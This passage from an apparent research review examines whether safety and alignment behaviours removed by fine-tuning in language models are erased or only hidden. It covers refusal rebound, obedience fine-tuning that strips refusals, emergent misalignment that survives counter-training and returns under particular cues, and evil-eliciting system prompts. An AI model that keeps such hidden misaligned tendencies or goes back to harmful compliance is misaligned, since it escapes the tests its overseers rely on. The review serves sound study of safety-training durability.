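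Huang and colleagues also report that the return was rapid however long the first phase had lasted. By contrast, Ji and colleagues reported that in their rebound test, models that had learned from more positive examples fell faster once the negative training began. Both teams used film reviews and the BeaverTails safety dataset, and the amounts of training overlap. Huang and colleagues' first phases lasted 128 to 1,024 steps at 16 examples per step, or about 2,000 to 16,000 examples.

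Differences in measurement may explain the disagreement. Ji and colleagues scored their models' answers after a few fixed amounts of negative training. Huang and colleagues compared curves of behavior and gave no figure for the speed, so they could have missed a modest difference.

The training answers also differed. Huang and colleagues found that base models learned the human-written safe answers in BeaverTails poorly because these vary in style and quality, so the team replaced them with answers written by Qwen3-8B. Answers from a single source are probably more uniform, so the models' outputs may have narrowed early and stayed narrow. The finding fits the theory only if something like this happened, because the theory otherwise predicts a stronger rebound whenever longer training narrows the outputs.

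The speed of a return would not help someone infer a disposition, whether or not it depends on the length of the first phase. If it does not, the relationship that defines rebound in the elasticity account is absent. If it does, the speed changes with the amount of fine-tuning even though the pretrained model stays the same.

### What uniform answers do

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of narrow outputs by training Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe answers to the same harmful requests. In the narrowest set, every answer was "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The second drew on ten such refusals. The third used full answers written by Qwen3-8B, and the fourth, the most diverse, contained those answers rewritten in ten styles, including poetic, witty and technical.

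Models that had learned from more diverse answers reached higher safety scores. During later training on unsafe answers, scores fell faster for models that had learned from less diverse answers. Because those models also started with lower scores, Huang and colleagues compared the rates of decline at equal scores, and the difference remained.

This is some of the best evidence for the training view. All four versions used the same pretrained model and the same harmful requests, and differed only in the safe answers. Any disposition the pretrained model had therefore cannot explain why they reversed at different speeds.

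It is less certain that uniformity was the cause. The stock refusal is eight words long, while full answers give a model many more tokens to learn from and may include reasons for refusing. Huang and colleagues ranked the four versions by how they had made them and did not measure how narrow the models' outputs were. They also trained and tested on the same set of requests, so the scores measure how well the models kept what they had learned about those requests, not whether they had acquired a disposition that extends to new ones.

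They repeated the reversal with Alpaca in place of unsafe answers. Alpaca has little to do with safety, so the driving force should be small and most of the decline in safety should come from the rebound. Narrowly trained models again lost their safety faster. But Alpaca consists of requests and helpful replies, so training on it favors compliance over refusal. The models had also been trained on it during the warm-up, just before the safety phase. Some of the decline may therefore come from the driving force of familiar data.

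### Relearning from an equal score

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a behavior into models, counter-trained them, and then re-exposed them to see how quickly the behavior returned. It returned faster after a longer first phase, an effect they call rehearsal priming, in all four settings: safety, emergent misalignment, and sentiment in both directions. To make the starting points equal, they tested checkpoints from the counter-training every 128 steps until they found the interval where the score came back to its original level. They then tested every step in that interval and chose the closest match, separately for each seed. For safety and sentiment, the match had to be within half a percentage point.

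The same formulas show how models with equal scores can learn at different speeds. Suppose two models give aligned answers 60% of the time, and both have a non-aligned concentration of 0.1. One has no history with the behavior and spreads its aligned answers evenly over ten phrasings. The other has been through a first phase and counter-training. Half of its aligned answers still use the phrasing from the first phase, and the rest are spread evenly over five others.

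Both models now train on that one phrasing. The driving force is 0.1 for the model with no history and 0.5 for the model with a history. Adding the rebound forces of −0.02 and −0.14 gives totals of 0.08 and 0.36. The model with a history therefore improves 4.5 times as fast from the same score, and the difference comes entirely from fine-tuning.

The trace Huang and colleagues measured in Gemma-2-2B was a raised probability for first-phase answers. It grew most clearly with the length of the first phase in the safety setting. In the sentiment setting, most of the increase was already present after the shortest first phase. For one seed that learned positive reviews first, the typical probability per token was 5.0% in the original model, 5.5% after a first phase of 128 steps, and 5.6% after 1,024.

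The results for emergent misalignment were noisier. All three seeds showed a trace at every first-phase length. In two of them it was largest after the longest first phase, but in the third the probability rose from 9.8% in the original model to 12.5% after 128 steps and 14.6% after 512, then fell to 11.9% after 1,024.

The original model had had neither the first phase of training nor the counter-training, so part of the difference may have come from the counter-training. Training on hostile film reviews also teaches a model how favorable ones are worded. The growth in the difference from short to long first phases is better evidence, but another possible explanation is that models with a longer first phase had more training, and earlier training can make later learning faster in general. Huang and colleagues do not describe a group that received an equal amount of unrelated training.

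Rehearsal priming closely resembles relearning savings, an older idea that researchers have long applied to neural networks. In 1989, when psychologists were reporting that networks lost old material catastrophically as they learned new material, Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg used savings to show that the loss was less complete than it looked. Measuring savings can detect what a test of current answers misses, but researchers need a suitable control to determine what the network saved.

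Zhou's experiment with invented facts has that control, since the model had seen the names and answers in the comparison facts but never paired with each other. Zhou also taught the model wrong answers to some of the same questions. This gave it no advantage in relearning the right answers, so practice at answering the questions was not enough to produce one.

Every relearning run began with a new optimizer, so the advantage was in the weights and not in leftover optimizer state. The advantage was greatest after about two updates and had nearly vanished by the sixteenth, so checking the model only every 20 steps would have missed it.

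When relearning began, the model's odds of answering correctly were still about 1.5 times as high for facts it had learned before as for the comparison facts. The relearning advantage remained after two statistical adjustments for this gap, though both depend on having enough facts with similar starting points. Zhou had planned to wait until the answer distributions were practically the same, but the threshold for this was smaller than the usual difference between two runs that differed only in their random seed.

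Huang and colleagues match more loosely, because they equate only a single score and let the rest of the distribution vary. This is acceptable for their purpose, since they were looking for a difference that the score does not capture. However, "back to baseline" then means only that the score has returned to its baseline value, and the model may still differ in other ways.

These results suggest that savings are a poor guide to whether a behavior came from pretraining or fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can create savings, as it did with Zhou's facts, and Plantinga and colleagues found them for a language that speech models had learned and then lost. Luo and colleagues also found that rules from pretraining lost their relearning advantage after long enough fine-tuning.

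### Whether "artifact" is the right word

A defender of the disposition view can accept all these findings and still object to calling them artifacts. A model can only store a disposition in its weights, which affect later training through the model's current answers and through the kernel. Pretraining shaped both. If pretraining left a model inclined to comply with harmful requests, part of that inclination might be that training on one compliant answer readily raises the probability of many others. Rebound and rapid relearning would then be how the model stores the disposition, and describing the mechanism would not show that the disposition doesn't exist.

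This reply is largely right about re-exposure. By the time the third phase begins, the model has a latent harmful tendency that the first phase created and counter-training hid. Huang and colleagues' results support this, because after a longer first phase, their models were faster to regain broadly harmful behavior, not just the wording of the bad advice. The trace left by the first phase changes what the model will do next, so "artifact" is a poor name for it.

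Huang and colleagues limit their account to fine-tuning because they do not expect the kernel to stay stable during pretraining. Their theory therefore does not rule out that pretraining leaves behind dispositions that contribute to snap-back.

But the reply does not justify inferring a behavior's origin from snap-back. If a few hundred steps of fine-tuning leave a trace that speeds up relearning, rapid relearning cannot show that the behavior came from pretraining. The speed of a reversal is also a poor measure of how strong the earlier disposition was, because models with identical pretraining reversed at different speeds after learning different refusals.

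The rebound of −0.71 in the stock-refusal calculation can fairly be called an artifact, because it came almost entirely from the uniformity of the new answers. A model with the same score and pretraining but more varied answers rebounded about a ninth as much. A researcher who took the faster reversal as a sign of a stronger earlier disposition would be measuring how repetitive the safety data was.

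## Whether a behavior that disappears is erased or only hidden

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, calling it catastrophic interference. Researchers usually detect it as a drop in test scores. Scores can drop either because the weights no longer contain what the behavior needs or because the model has stopped using it, even though the weights still contain it.

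The disposition view requires the behavior to be only hidden, because a disposition can snap back only if some of it has survived. If none has, a quick return must be new learning.

### Forgetting that a little retraining reverses

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) start with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused every harmful request in a standard test. After ten passes over ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, it refused none. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with the original model's refusals, and its safety score rose from 0% to about 99%. They call this spurious forgetting, meaning that performance falls but the underlying knowledge stays in the model.

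Ten refusals could teach a model to refuse anew rather than restore a hidden behavior, so this result is weak evidence about whether the behavior was erased or only hidden. The main experiment avoids this problem by using facts about invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. A new model learned statements about 100,000 of these people in pretraining. A second stage taught it to answer questions about the same people without adding any facts. In the last stage, the model learned to answer questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its earlier training.

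Accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 steps. To find out what remained, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of the model saved throughout training. Each copy got one pass on questions about half of the original people and was then tested on the other half. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of training scored 96%.

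Almost all of the drop was therefore a loss of access. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", their term for the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular kind of task. (It is unrelated to safety here.) As evidence, they found that the first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as the earlier question-answering stage, as if undoing it. Later steps moved the lower layers, closest to the input, in very different directions.

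This suggested keeping the lower layers fixed. Freezing them raised final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%, while the model still learned more than 99% of the new answers. The best other method that stored no old data reached 23% at that level of new learning. But mixing in 20% of the old data raised accuracy to 77%, so changes in the lower layers explain only part of the loss.

Freezing six layers of the Llama model also kept its refusals almost intact, with harmful requests succeeding 1% of the time instead of nearly 100%. This result is harder to interpret because a model with fewer trainable layers may learn less from the ten obedience examples.

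*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a general reason why a model's outputs can be misleading about whether information has been erased. It divides a model into a backbone, which builds internal representations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Training can make the decoder stop using a piece of information, so the outputs reveal almost nothing about it. The backbone alone determines how much of that information the representations still contain.

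### Two timescales

Zheng and colleagues found little erasure over 62,500 steps, but hidden material doesn't last indefinitely. Luo and colleagues measured both erasure and hiding in an experiment with an artificial grammar, where they knew every rule the model had learned.

Each sentence in this grammar starts as a single symbol, which expands into two others. Each of those expands into two more, and after four levels there are 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six possible expansions, which work like synonyms. A small transformer (the standard architecture for language models) learned the full grammar. Luo and colleagues then deleted three of the six expansions for every symbol and fine-tuned the model on sentences that used only the other three.

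They measure outputs by the share of deleted expansions in sentences the model generates, which starts at one half and falls almost to zero. To measure internal change, they replace one expansion in a sentence with a deleted synonym and compare the model's internal activity on the two versions. If the model still treats the two expansions as synonyms, the similarity is close to 1. It stayed there long after the deleted expansions had disappeared from the outputs. The model could also still use the deleted expansions as context, since it predicted the next token almost perfectly after text that contained them.

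Expansions at higher levels of the hierarchy disappeared more slowly. In theory and in the measurements, each level took about √3 times as long as the one below it, so the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. Higher levels affect the next token less strongly, so deleting an expansion there produces a weaker training signal. The slower disappearance therefore did not indicate that the rule was stored more firmly.

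To explain the gap between hiding and erasure, Luo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of weight movement. Adam keeps the size of each step close to the learning rate, however large the gradient is. While the model still produces deleted expansions, the gradient keeps pushing the weights in a consistent direction, and the steps add up:

distance ≈ learning rate × steps.

Once the outputs fit the new data, most of what remains is noise from the random choice of examples in each batch. Steps in random directions partly cancel. A hundred steps of one unit in the same direction cover 100 units, but a hundred steps forward or backward at random typically end about ten units from the start. So for noise,

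distance ≈ learning rate × √steps.

Suppose that hiding a behavior and erasing it each require the weights to move some fixed distance. Solving for the number of steps gives

steps to hide ∝ 1 / learning rate,

steps to erase ∝ 1 / learning rate².

Luo and colleagues tested this with three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. The output curves coincided when plotted against steps × learning rate, and the curves for the internal measure coincided when plotted against steps × learning rate².

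In a second test, they changed the loss so that it stopped pushing a token down once the token was already very unlikely. The rate of deleted expansions then leveled off at a low value instead of continuing to fall, but the internal measure declined exactly as before. The erasure was therefore not just further suppression of the output.

The difference between the two laws matters when comparing training runs. Suppose suppression takes 100 steps and erasure takes 10,000. Tripling the learning rate reduces these to about 33 and 1,111 steps. If both runs stop at 5,000 steps, neither model shows the behavior, but only the run with the higher learning rate has erased it. If a researcher then retrained both models, the behavior would return faster in the model trained at the lower rate, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it had been more firmly established there to begin with.

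Shortening the second run to offset its higher learning rate does not remove the problem. At triple the rate, the run would have a third as many steps, or 1,667, which is still enough to erase the behavior. Two runs with the same learning rate × steps can therefore suppress a behavior equally but differ in whether they erase it.

Real erasure is gradual, so the sharp thresholds are a simplification. The square law also depends on other settings. Weight decay, a common option that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, pulls the weights away from their pretrained values. When the decay was strong enough to outpace the noise, erasure time was proportional to 1 / (learning rate × decay strength). Under that law, tripling the rate in the example would cut erasure time to 3,333 steps instead of 1,111. Pulling the weights toward their pretrained values could preserve the deleted expansions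 for the whole run, without slowing their disappearance from the outputs.

Zheng and colleagues' results give a rough check on the law for hiding. With plain gradient descent, halving the learning rate delayed the drop in accuracy from about 3,000 steps to 6,000, as the law predicts. With AdamW, cutting the rate tenfold, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷, delayed the drop only fivefold, from about 200 steps to 1,000. A lower rate delayed the drop in both cases, but the exact proportion may not hold outside the grammar.

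### Relearning before and after erasure

Luo and colleagues looked for the same gap in natural language. They trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched randomly between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French disappeared from its outputs well before step 100. After about step 100, its internal activity also began to change, and it gradually stopped distinguishing coherent French sentences from the same words in scrambled order. Fine-tuning on French instead had the equivalent effect on English, and a model trained on English and Turkish behaved similarly.

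They then retrained copies of the model on bilingual text. A copy from step 100, which had already stopped writing French, recovered it almost immediately. Copies from step 1,000 onward took much longer, nearly as long as a model that had only learned English. These late copies still learned faster than an untrained network, but so did the English-only model, so most of their advantage came from knowing English rather than from any French they had retained.

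The gap was much narrower in the bilingual fine-tuning than in the grammar, where it spanned orders of magnitude. The bilingual fine-tuning also used a single learning rate, so it shows two stages but doesn't test the scaling laws. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen coding models to use only one style of indentation or text formatting, they saw a similar separation in only some cases.

Slow relearning isn't a reliable sign of erasure either, because a model can fully represent a behavior and still relearn it slowly. In the grammar, relearning took longer after longer fine-tuning, and the slowdown began while the internal measure was still near its maximum. Fine-tuning kept making the deleted expansions less probable, so retraining had more suppression to undo. At the bottom level, the fine-tuned model always needed more steps than an untrained network, even when its representation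 of the rules was intact. This relearning test used only one random seed.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) calls forgetting reversible if relearning almost restores the original performance, and irreversible if a large deficit remains. Under that definition, whether a behavior counts as erased or hidden depends on how much relearning the test includes. A heavily suppressed behavior looks erased if the test includes too little. Enough relearning teaches the model an erased behavior again, so the behavior looks as if it had only been hidden.

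### Old facts that return on their own

In the examples so far, hidden knowledge came back only after relevant retraining. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it returned while the model was training only on new facts.

They also used invented biographies. They split the possible answers to each question into two halves and pretrained a transformer on two groups of 2,000 people, with group A's answers all from the first half and group B's all from the second. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half.

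In a standard transformer, recall of facts about group A fell to 53% by step 30, climbed back to 93%, and then declined to 75%. None of those facts appeared in the fine-tuning data. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall did not collapse and fell only to 94% over 1,000 steps.

Palit and colleagues explain the pattern with a much simpler network that stores each fact as a key and a value. The key represents the question, such as a particular person's hometown, and the value is the answer. Each key has a part common to all keys and a part of its own:

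key = √α × shared part + √(1 − α) × individual part.

Here α is between 0 and 1 and sets how much the keys have in common. Questions about hometowns, for example, all have similar wording. The network turns a key into a hidden state, a list of numbers that determines the answer. It then rescales the hidden state to a fixed length and converts the result into probabilities. The rescaling step is called normalization and occurs in all modern transformers.

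Because the keys overlap, a training step on one new fact also moves the hidden states of old facts. Averaged over the new facts,

change in each old hidden state ≈ −α × average error on the new facts.

The average error is large at first because all the new answers lie in one half of the vocabulary and the model has not yet learned to favor that half. Every hidden state therefore moves in the same direction, toward group B's answers. Group A's correct answers fall below answers from the other half in the ranking, but their order within their own half hardly changes. When recall was lowest, the simple network recalled only 17% of group A's facts, yet for 93% of them it still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in group A's half.

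The shift reverses because normalization fixes the length of the hidden state, so a larger common part leaves a smaller individual part. Early on, the individual parts of the new facts point to wrong answers, so shrinking them reduces the loss. Once they point to the right answers, shrinking them increases the loss, and training removes the common shift from new and old facts alike.

Let s be the length of the common shift, σ the length of the individual part, and d the number of values in a hidden state. The shift grows at a speed of

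α√d × σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2).

γ_sh measures how much the shared direction favors the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and γ_ind measures the same for the individual parts. Only the expression in parentheses in the numerator can change sign. With s = 2 and σ = 1, early values of γ_sh = 0.5 and γ_ind = −1 make this expression 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, γ_sh is near 0 and γ_ind might be 1, which makes the expression about −2, so the shift shrinks. These values are invented, but their signs match the measured ones.

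Removing any one of the three ingredients breaks the pattern:

- With less overlap between keys, the collapse slows until only gradual forgetting remains.
- With new answers drawn from the whole vocabulary, the errors no longer agree on a direction, and forgetting is again gradual.
- Without normalization, the term containing γ_ind disappears from the equation, and the old facts collapse and never recover.

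The final decline occurs because each old fact also moves a little on its own, depending on which new keys resemble its key, and nothing in the equations reverses these individual movements. In the transformer, subtracting the common part of the change removed the collapse entirely and left only this slow decline.

The timing of the recovery depends on how much of the new material the model has learned. Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size in a transformer with only attention layers. The lowest point moved from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. Higher learning rates also made the collapse deeper. If such a model were tested at a few fixed steps, changing only the learning rate could make the old behavior appear lost, recovering or intact.

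### The same pattern in a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues started with 422 facts, of which OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, recalled 87%. An ordinary pretrained model's answers are not neatly divided, so the researchers fine-tuned the model on new facts whose answers began with different tokens from the old ones. The new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, citizenships and languages in one version, and about real products and their manufacturers in the other.

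When the model was trained on facts about invented people, its recall of the old facts collapsed, then partly recovered as it learned the new ones. When it was trained on facts about real products, recall declined and did not recover. The proposed explanation is that a product's name hints at its maker, as a car's name suggests a carmaker. The shared direction therefore keeps helping the model with the new facts, and training does not push the model to stop using it. An invented person's name gives no such hint, so the model has to learn each fact separately.

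They also edited the weights to test whether the old facts were still there. For each weight matrix, they calculated the change from fine-tuning and removed the strongest direction of that change.

| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts recalled after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
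| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. The edited model recalled fewer of the new facts, but the edit did more than return it to an earlier point in training. With the real products, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same level of new learning. Most of the loss that training never reversed was therefore a loss of access, so a behavior that doesn't recover spontaneously isn't necessarily gone.

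Palit and colleagues expect recovery through normalization to be weaker on real data, though the collapse may be more general. They studied only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in ways other than whether the names contained hints.

The slow decline in Palit and colleagues' simple network also differs from the one in Luo and colleagues' grammar experiment. Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning data contained nothing new, so once the model had adapted, the weights moved mainly because of noise. In Palit and colleagues' network, each old fact drifts consistently toward the answer of the new fact with the most similar key. In their analysis, the learning rate changes only the speed of this process, so tripling it would make the decline three times faster, rather than the nine times predicted by the square law. Counter-training usually contains new material too, so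 the square law may overstate how much a higher learning rate accelerates erasure.

### What recovery leaves open about origin

All these experiments support the disposition view's claim that a behavior can disappear from a model's outputs while much of what produced it survives. Defenders of the training view can accept this, but they object to inferring from a behavior's survival that it originated in pretraining.

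In the experiments above, the hidden material came from pretraining, but only because the researchers had put it there. Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on facts about five groups of 20,000 new people, one group after another. Facts about these groups showed the same spurious forgetting when the model was trained on the next group. With only 20 or 200 people in each group, there was little forgetting of any kind. Palit and colleagues' equations likewise have no term for when the model learned a fact.

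Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) give an even clearer example in *Reawakening knowledge*. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 100 news articles that were not in its pretraining data. The model went through the articles five times in a fixed order, with ten training steps on each article per pass. As expected, it got worse at predicting the first article while it trained on the others. But during the second pass, it started to improve again after about the sixtieth article, and by the time it returned to the first article, it had regained more than half of what it had lost. The model did not recover in this way when the order changed at random on each pass.

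Here, material first introduced in fine-tuning returns without retraining on it. Yang and colleagues found a weaker form of the effect in networks with no pretraining, so pretraining strengthens this kind of recovery but isn't necessary for it.

A defender of the disposition view might reply that what a model learns in pretraining is more durable. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) offers some support for this. It compares shallow forgetting, which occurs in a network's final outputs, with deep forgetting, which occurs in the internal features those outputs depend on. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting as they learned a series of tasks.

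But those tasks came after pretraining, so the result doesn't separate the two origins. The networks may have retained what they learned from each task, or the pretrained features may have been good enough for the tasks from the beginning. The test for deep forgetting trains a new, simple classifier on the network's features, and that classifier would succeed in either case. If the first explanation is right, extensive pretraining also makes behavior created by later training more durable.

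### From facts and grammar to dispositions

Facts suit these experiments because retraining a model on some of them can't teach it the rest. Dispositions are harder to test because a few examples can teach the whole tendency, so good performance on new prompts could come from either recovery or fresh learning.

Zheng and colleagues' ten refusals have this weakness, and so does a result in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). In that paper, a model lost much of its tendency to refuse after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples restored it. To show that the refusals had been hidden, one would have to train a comparable model that had no safety training on the same 50 examples and find that it learned to refuse more slowly.

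*When Safety Routing Breaks* also includes a test without retraining. Starting the model's answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 86% to 35% in a model with a small amount of earlier safety training, and from 60% to 2% in one with much more. A reduction alone is weak evidence that some of the safety training survived, because any language model may continue an apology with a refusal. The much larger proportional reduction in the second model is better evidence, although that model also had a lower success rate before the phrase was added.

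The grammar experiment applies less well to this question than it may seem to, because its internal measure shows that the model still understood the deleted expansions, not that it was inclined to use them. The fine-tuned model had lost that inclination. When Luo and colleagues gave it half a sentence that included deleted expansions and let it finish, it interpreted them correctly but wrote almost all of the second half with permitted ones.

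The network may also represent dispositions differently from facts. In Palit and colleagues' account, facts survive because their individual parts are separate from the common shift. The persona directions found by Nadaf and by Wang and colleagues, which change a model's answers on many subjects at once, look more like the common shift itself. If a disposition is a position along such a direction, training can move the model away from it and back quickly. This requires the direction to survive, but the model need not keep a record of its earlier position.

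*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) found that toxicity is spread across many layers, and that a method similar to one used to remove knowledge worked poorly on it. It also cites 2024 research in which training on human preferences made a model less toxic but left the components that promote toxic text in place. The training made small changes throughout the network that steered its activity around those components. This supports the idea that at least one harmful tendency can be hidden rather than erased, though by a different mechanism from the one for facts.

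*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a trained-in disposition can be present in a model without appearing in its outputs. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model to prefer owls. The original model did not mention owls in any of 300 answers to questions about choosing an animal. They had the fine-tuned model write sequences of numbers, trained a fresh copy of the original on those numbers, and repeated this for ten generations. The last models still mentioned owls in 21% of their answers.

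When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the standing instructions used in training, the models stopped mentioning owls entirely. Their internal activity was still shifted toward the owl preference on every question. Adding a last-generation model's shift to the original model made it mention owls, even without the system prompt. A change of prompt hid the preference, rather than further training, so this isn't an example of forgetting. But it does show that a hidden disposition can be one that fine-tuning created and the original model did not display.

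The best evidence that emergent misalignment can be hidden rather than erased comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who trained misaligned models further on harmless conversations and found that certain cues still brought the misalignment back. They conclude that such training removes the misalignment that appears everywhere but can leave some that appears only in particular contexts. They found these contexts hard to predict, so a model that passes every test may still have the behavior.

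Internal measurements would avoid this problem if researchers knew what to look for. Rao and colleagues found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of emergent misalignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measured internal activity associated with traits such as power-seeking. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on correct advice changed its power-seeking reading without making its behavior less aligned, and the additional change from harmful advice was only about half as large. A shifted reading after counter-training is therefore weak evidence of a hidden disposition unless the shift is larger than in a model given the same amount of harmless training.

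## Learning rate, training length and optimizer state

A behavior that survives 1,000 steps of counter-training sounds durable, but the number of steps means little without the learning rate. With Adam, a weight whose gradient stays constant moves by about one learning rate per step, so over a whole run

movement of the weight ≈ the learning rates of all steps, added up.

At 2 × 10⁻⁷, the lower of the two learning rates Huang and colleagues used, the learning rate summed over 1,000 steps is 0.0002. At 10⁻⁵, it reaches the same total in 20 steps. One team could therefore report that a behavior lasted 1,000 steps and another that it lasted 20, although both models had moved equally far. For most weights, the sum is closer to an upper limit on the distance moved, because steps driven by noise partly cancel, as in Luo and colleagues' law for erasure.

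The learning rate also usually changes during a run, following a schedule. Many schedules raise the rate from near zero to its peak during a warm-up, then lower it along a straight line or a cosine curve. The table shows the effect on a run of 1,000 steps with a peak rate of 10⁻⁵.

| Schedule | Sum of the rates | Share in the first 100 steps | Share in the last 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.010 | 10% | 10% |
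| Linear decay to zero | 0.005 | 19% | 1% |
| Cosine decay to zero | 0.005 | 20% | 0.2% |
| Warm-up for 100 steps, then cosine decay to zero | 0.005 | 10% | 0.2% |

In the cosine run without warm-up, 82% of the possible movement happens by step 500. If a behavior fades in the first half of the run and then levels off, it may look as if the remainder resists further training, when in fact training has nearly stopped. The same plateau under a constant learning rate would be better evidence of persistence.

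Warm-up has the opposite effect at the start of a run. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes two explanations for why it helps: small early steps let the model reach flatter regions of the loss before the rate rises, and they limit several sources of early instability in Adam. But warm-up also delays any reversal. A change that takes ten steps at the full rate needs about 44 steps if the rate rises linearly over the first 100.

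### What Adam carries from one phase to the next

The learning rate determines the size of a step only together with the optimizer state. For each weight, Adam combines the current gradient g with two running averages, m for gradients and v for their squares:

m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so Adam corrects them using the number of steps taken, t:

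m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

The update, in the form given in *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), is then

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Common values for the decay rates are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The first average then mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients, and the second reflects the last thousand. After a change of data, the second average is therefore out of date for much longer.

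Suppose a model has finished one phase of training with Adam. Its gradients now vary in direction from batch to batch, so for a given weight they average zero, but their squares average 1. The team then trains on new data that produces a constant gradient, and keeps the old optimizer state. The step count is high enough that Adam's bias corrections are negligible. After ten steps, the running average of the gradients has moved 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of the way to its new value, while the running average of their squares has moved only 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

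If the new gradient is 10, m is 6.5 and v is about 1.99, so the step is 6.5 / √1.99 ≈ 4.6 times the learning rate. If the new gradient is 0.1, m is 0.065 and v is 0.99, so the step is about 0.065 times the learning rate. With a reset optimizer, both averages contain only the new gradient, so each step is about equal to the learning rate in either case.

| New gradient compared with old | Tenth step, old state kept | Total after ten steps, old state kept | Total after ten steps, state reset |
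|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as large | 4.6 | 32 | 10 |
| The same size | 0.65 | 4.1 | 10 |
| A tenth as large | 0.065 | 0.4 | 10 |

(All movements are in learning rates.)

With the large new gradient, the model would move three times as far in ten steps as it would after an optimizer reset, which would look like snap-back. This could happen when the model has learned its first task so well that its gradients have become small, and the next dataset contradicts what it learned. With the small new gradient, the model would hardly move, which would look like persistence. Neither result depends on whether the behavior was latent or created.

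The false persistence would also last longer than the burst. In the large-gradient case, updates fall below twice the learning rate after about 280 steps, as the second average catches up. In the small-gradient case, updates take about 3,500 steps to reach half the learning rate. Many teams cap the size of gradients before Adam averages them, which would limit the burst but not the slowdown.

*Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026) tested the effect by exchanging optimizer state between pairs of networks that shared an ancestor but had different training histories. The exchange left the weights unchanged, so each network's initial outputs were the same whichever state it received. In one comparison, one network lost 0.0324 more of its specialization than the other over ten updates. Exchanging Adam's second-moment averages reversed the difference, to −0.0141, while exchanging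 the first-moment averages barely changed it. Resetting Adam brought the difference close to zero. Over these ten updates, the apparent difference in how firmly the networks held their specialization therefore came mostly from the optimizer.

It is less clear how often carried-over optimizer state affects published fine-tuning results. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) describes importing a model without its Adam averages as common practice, and doing so resets the optimizer. Carried-over state is therefore mainly a risk when researchers change the data within one continuing run. But after a reset, even data that differs only slightly from the model's predictions can change the model quickly.

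### Misalignment that appears late

Training settings can also determine whether a behavior appears at all. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, of 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and separately on secure code, for about 40 steps per run. The models completed 240 sentences, three times each, and another model scored their alignment from 0 to 10. A model counted as emergently misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the version trained on secure code. This comparison controls for damage that any fine-tuning might do.

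Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds. Three more did with one seed, for a total of seven misaligned runs. For each run, Schreiber and Goldstein identified the last saved checkpoint whose misalignment did not differ significantly from the secure version's. These checkpoints had acquired an average of 93% of the insecure-coding skill. Five had acquired at least 90%, and the other two had acquired 75% and 87%. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run had learned 93% of the task by step 8 and became misaligned only afterward.

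A checkpoint without a significant difference may still be slightly misaligned, so the true onset could be earlier. The late onset did not occur with bad medical advice, where all 12 models became misaligned and none could learn 90% of the task first. Some of this misalignment is probably the trained behavior itself, because the test questions are about harm and safety, which reckless medical advice directly concerns. But Huang and colleagues used bad advice, so the result for insecure code may not apply to their models.

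Schreiber and Goldstein also gave early-stopped models system prompts designed to bring out misalignment. Under a prompt asking for evil behavior, early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the version trained on secure code and 74% for the fully trained version, so most of the early-stopped model's vulnerability did not come from insecure code. Under several such prompts, early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained version's 52% to 53% and far above the secure version's 21% to 27%. In Qwen3-235B, the tendency had largely formed before the ordinary test detected it, and the last training steps mainly made it visible.

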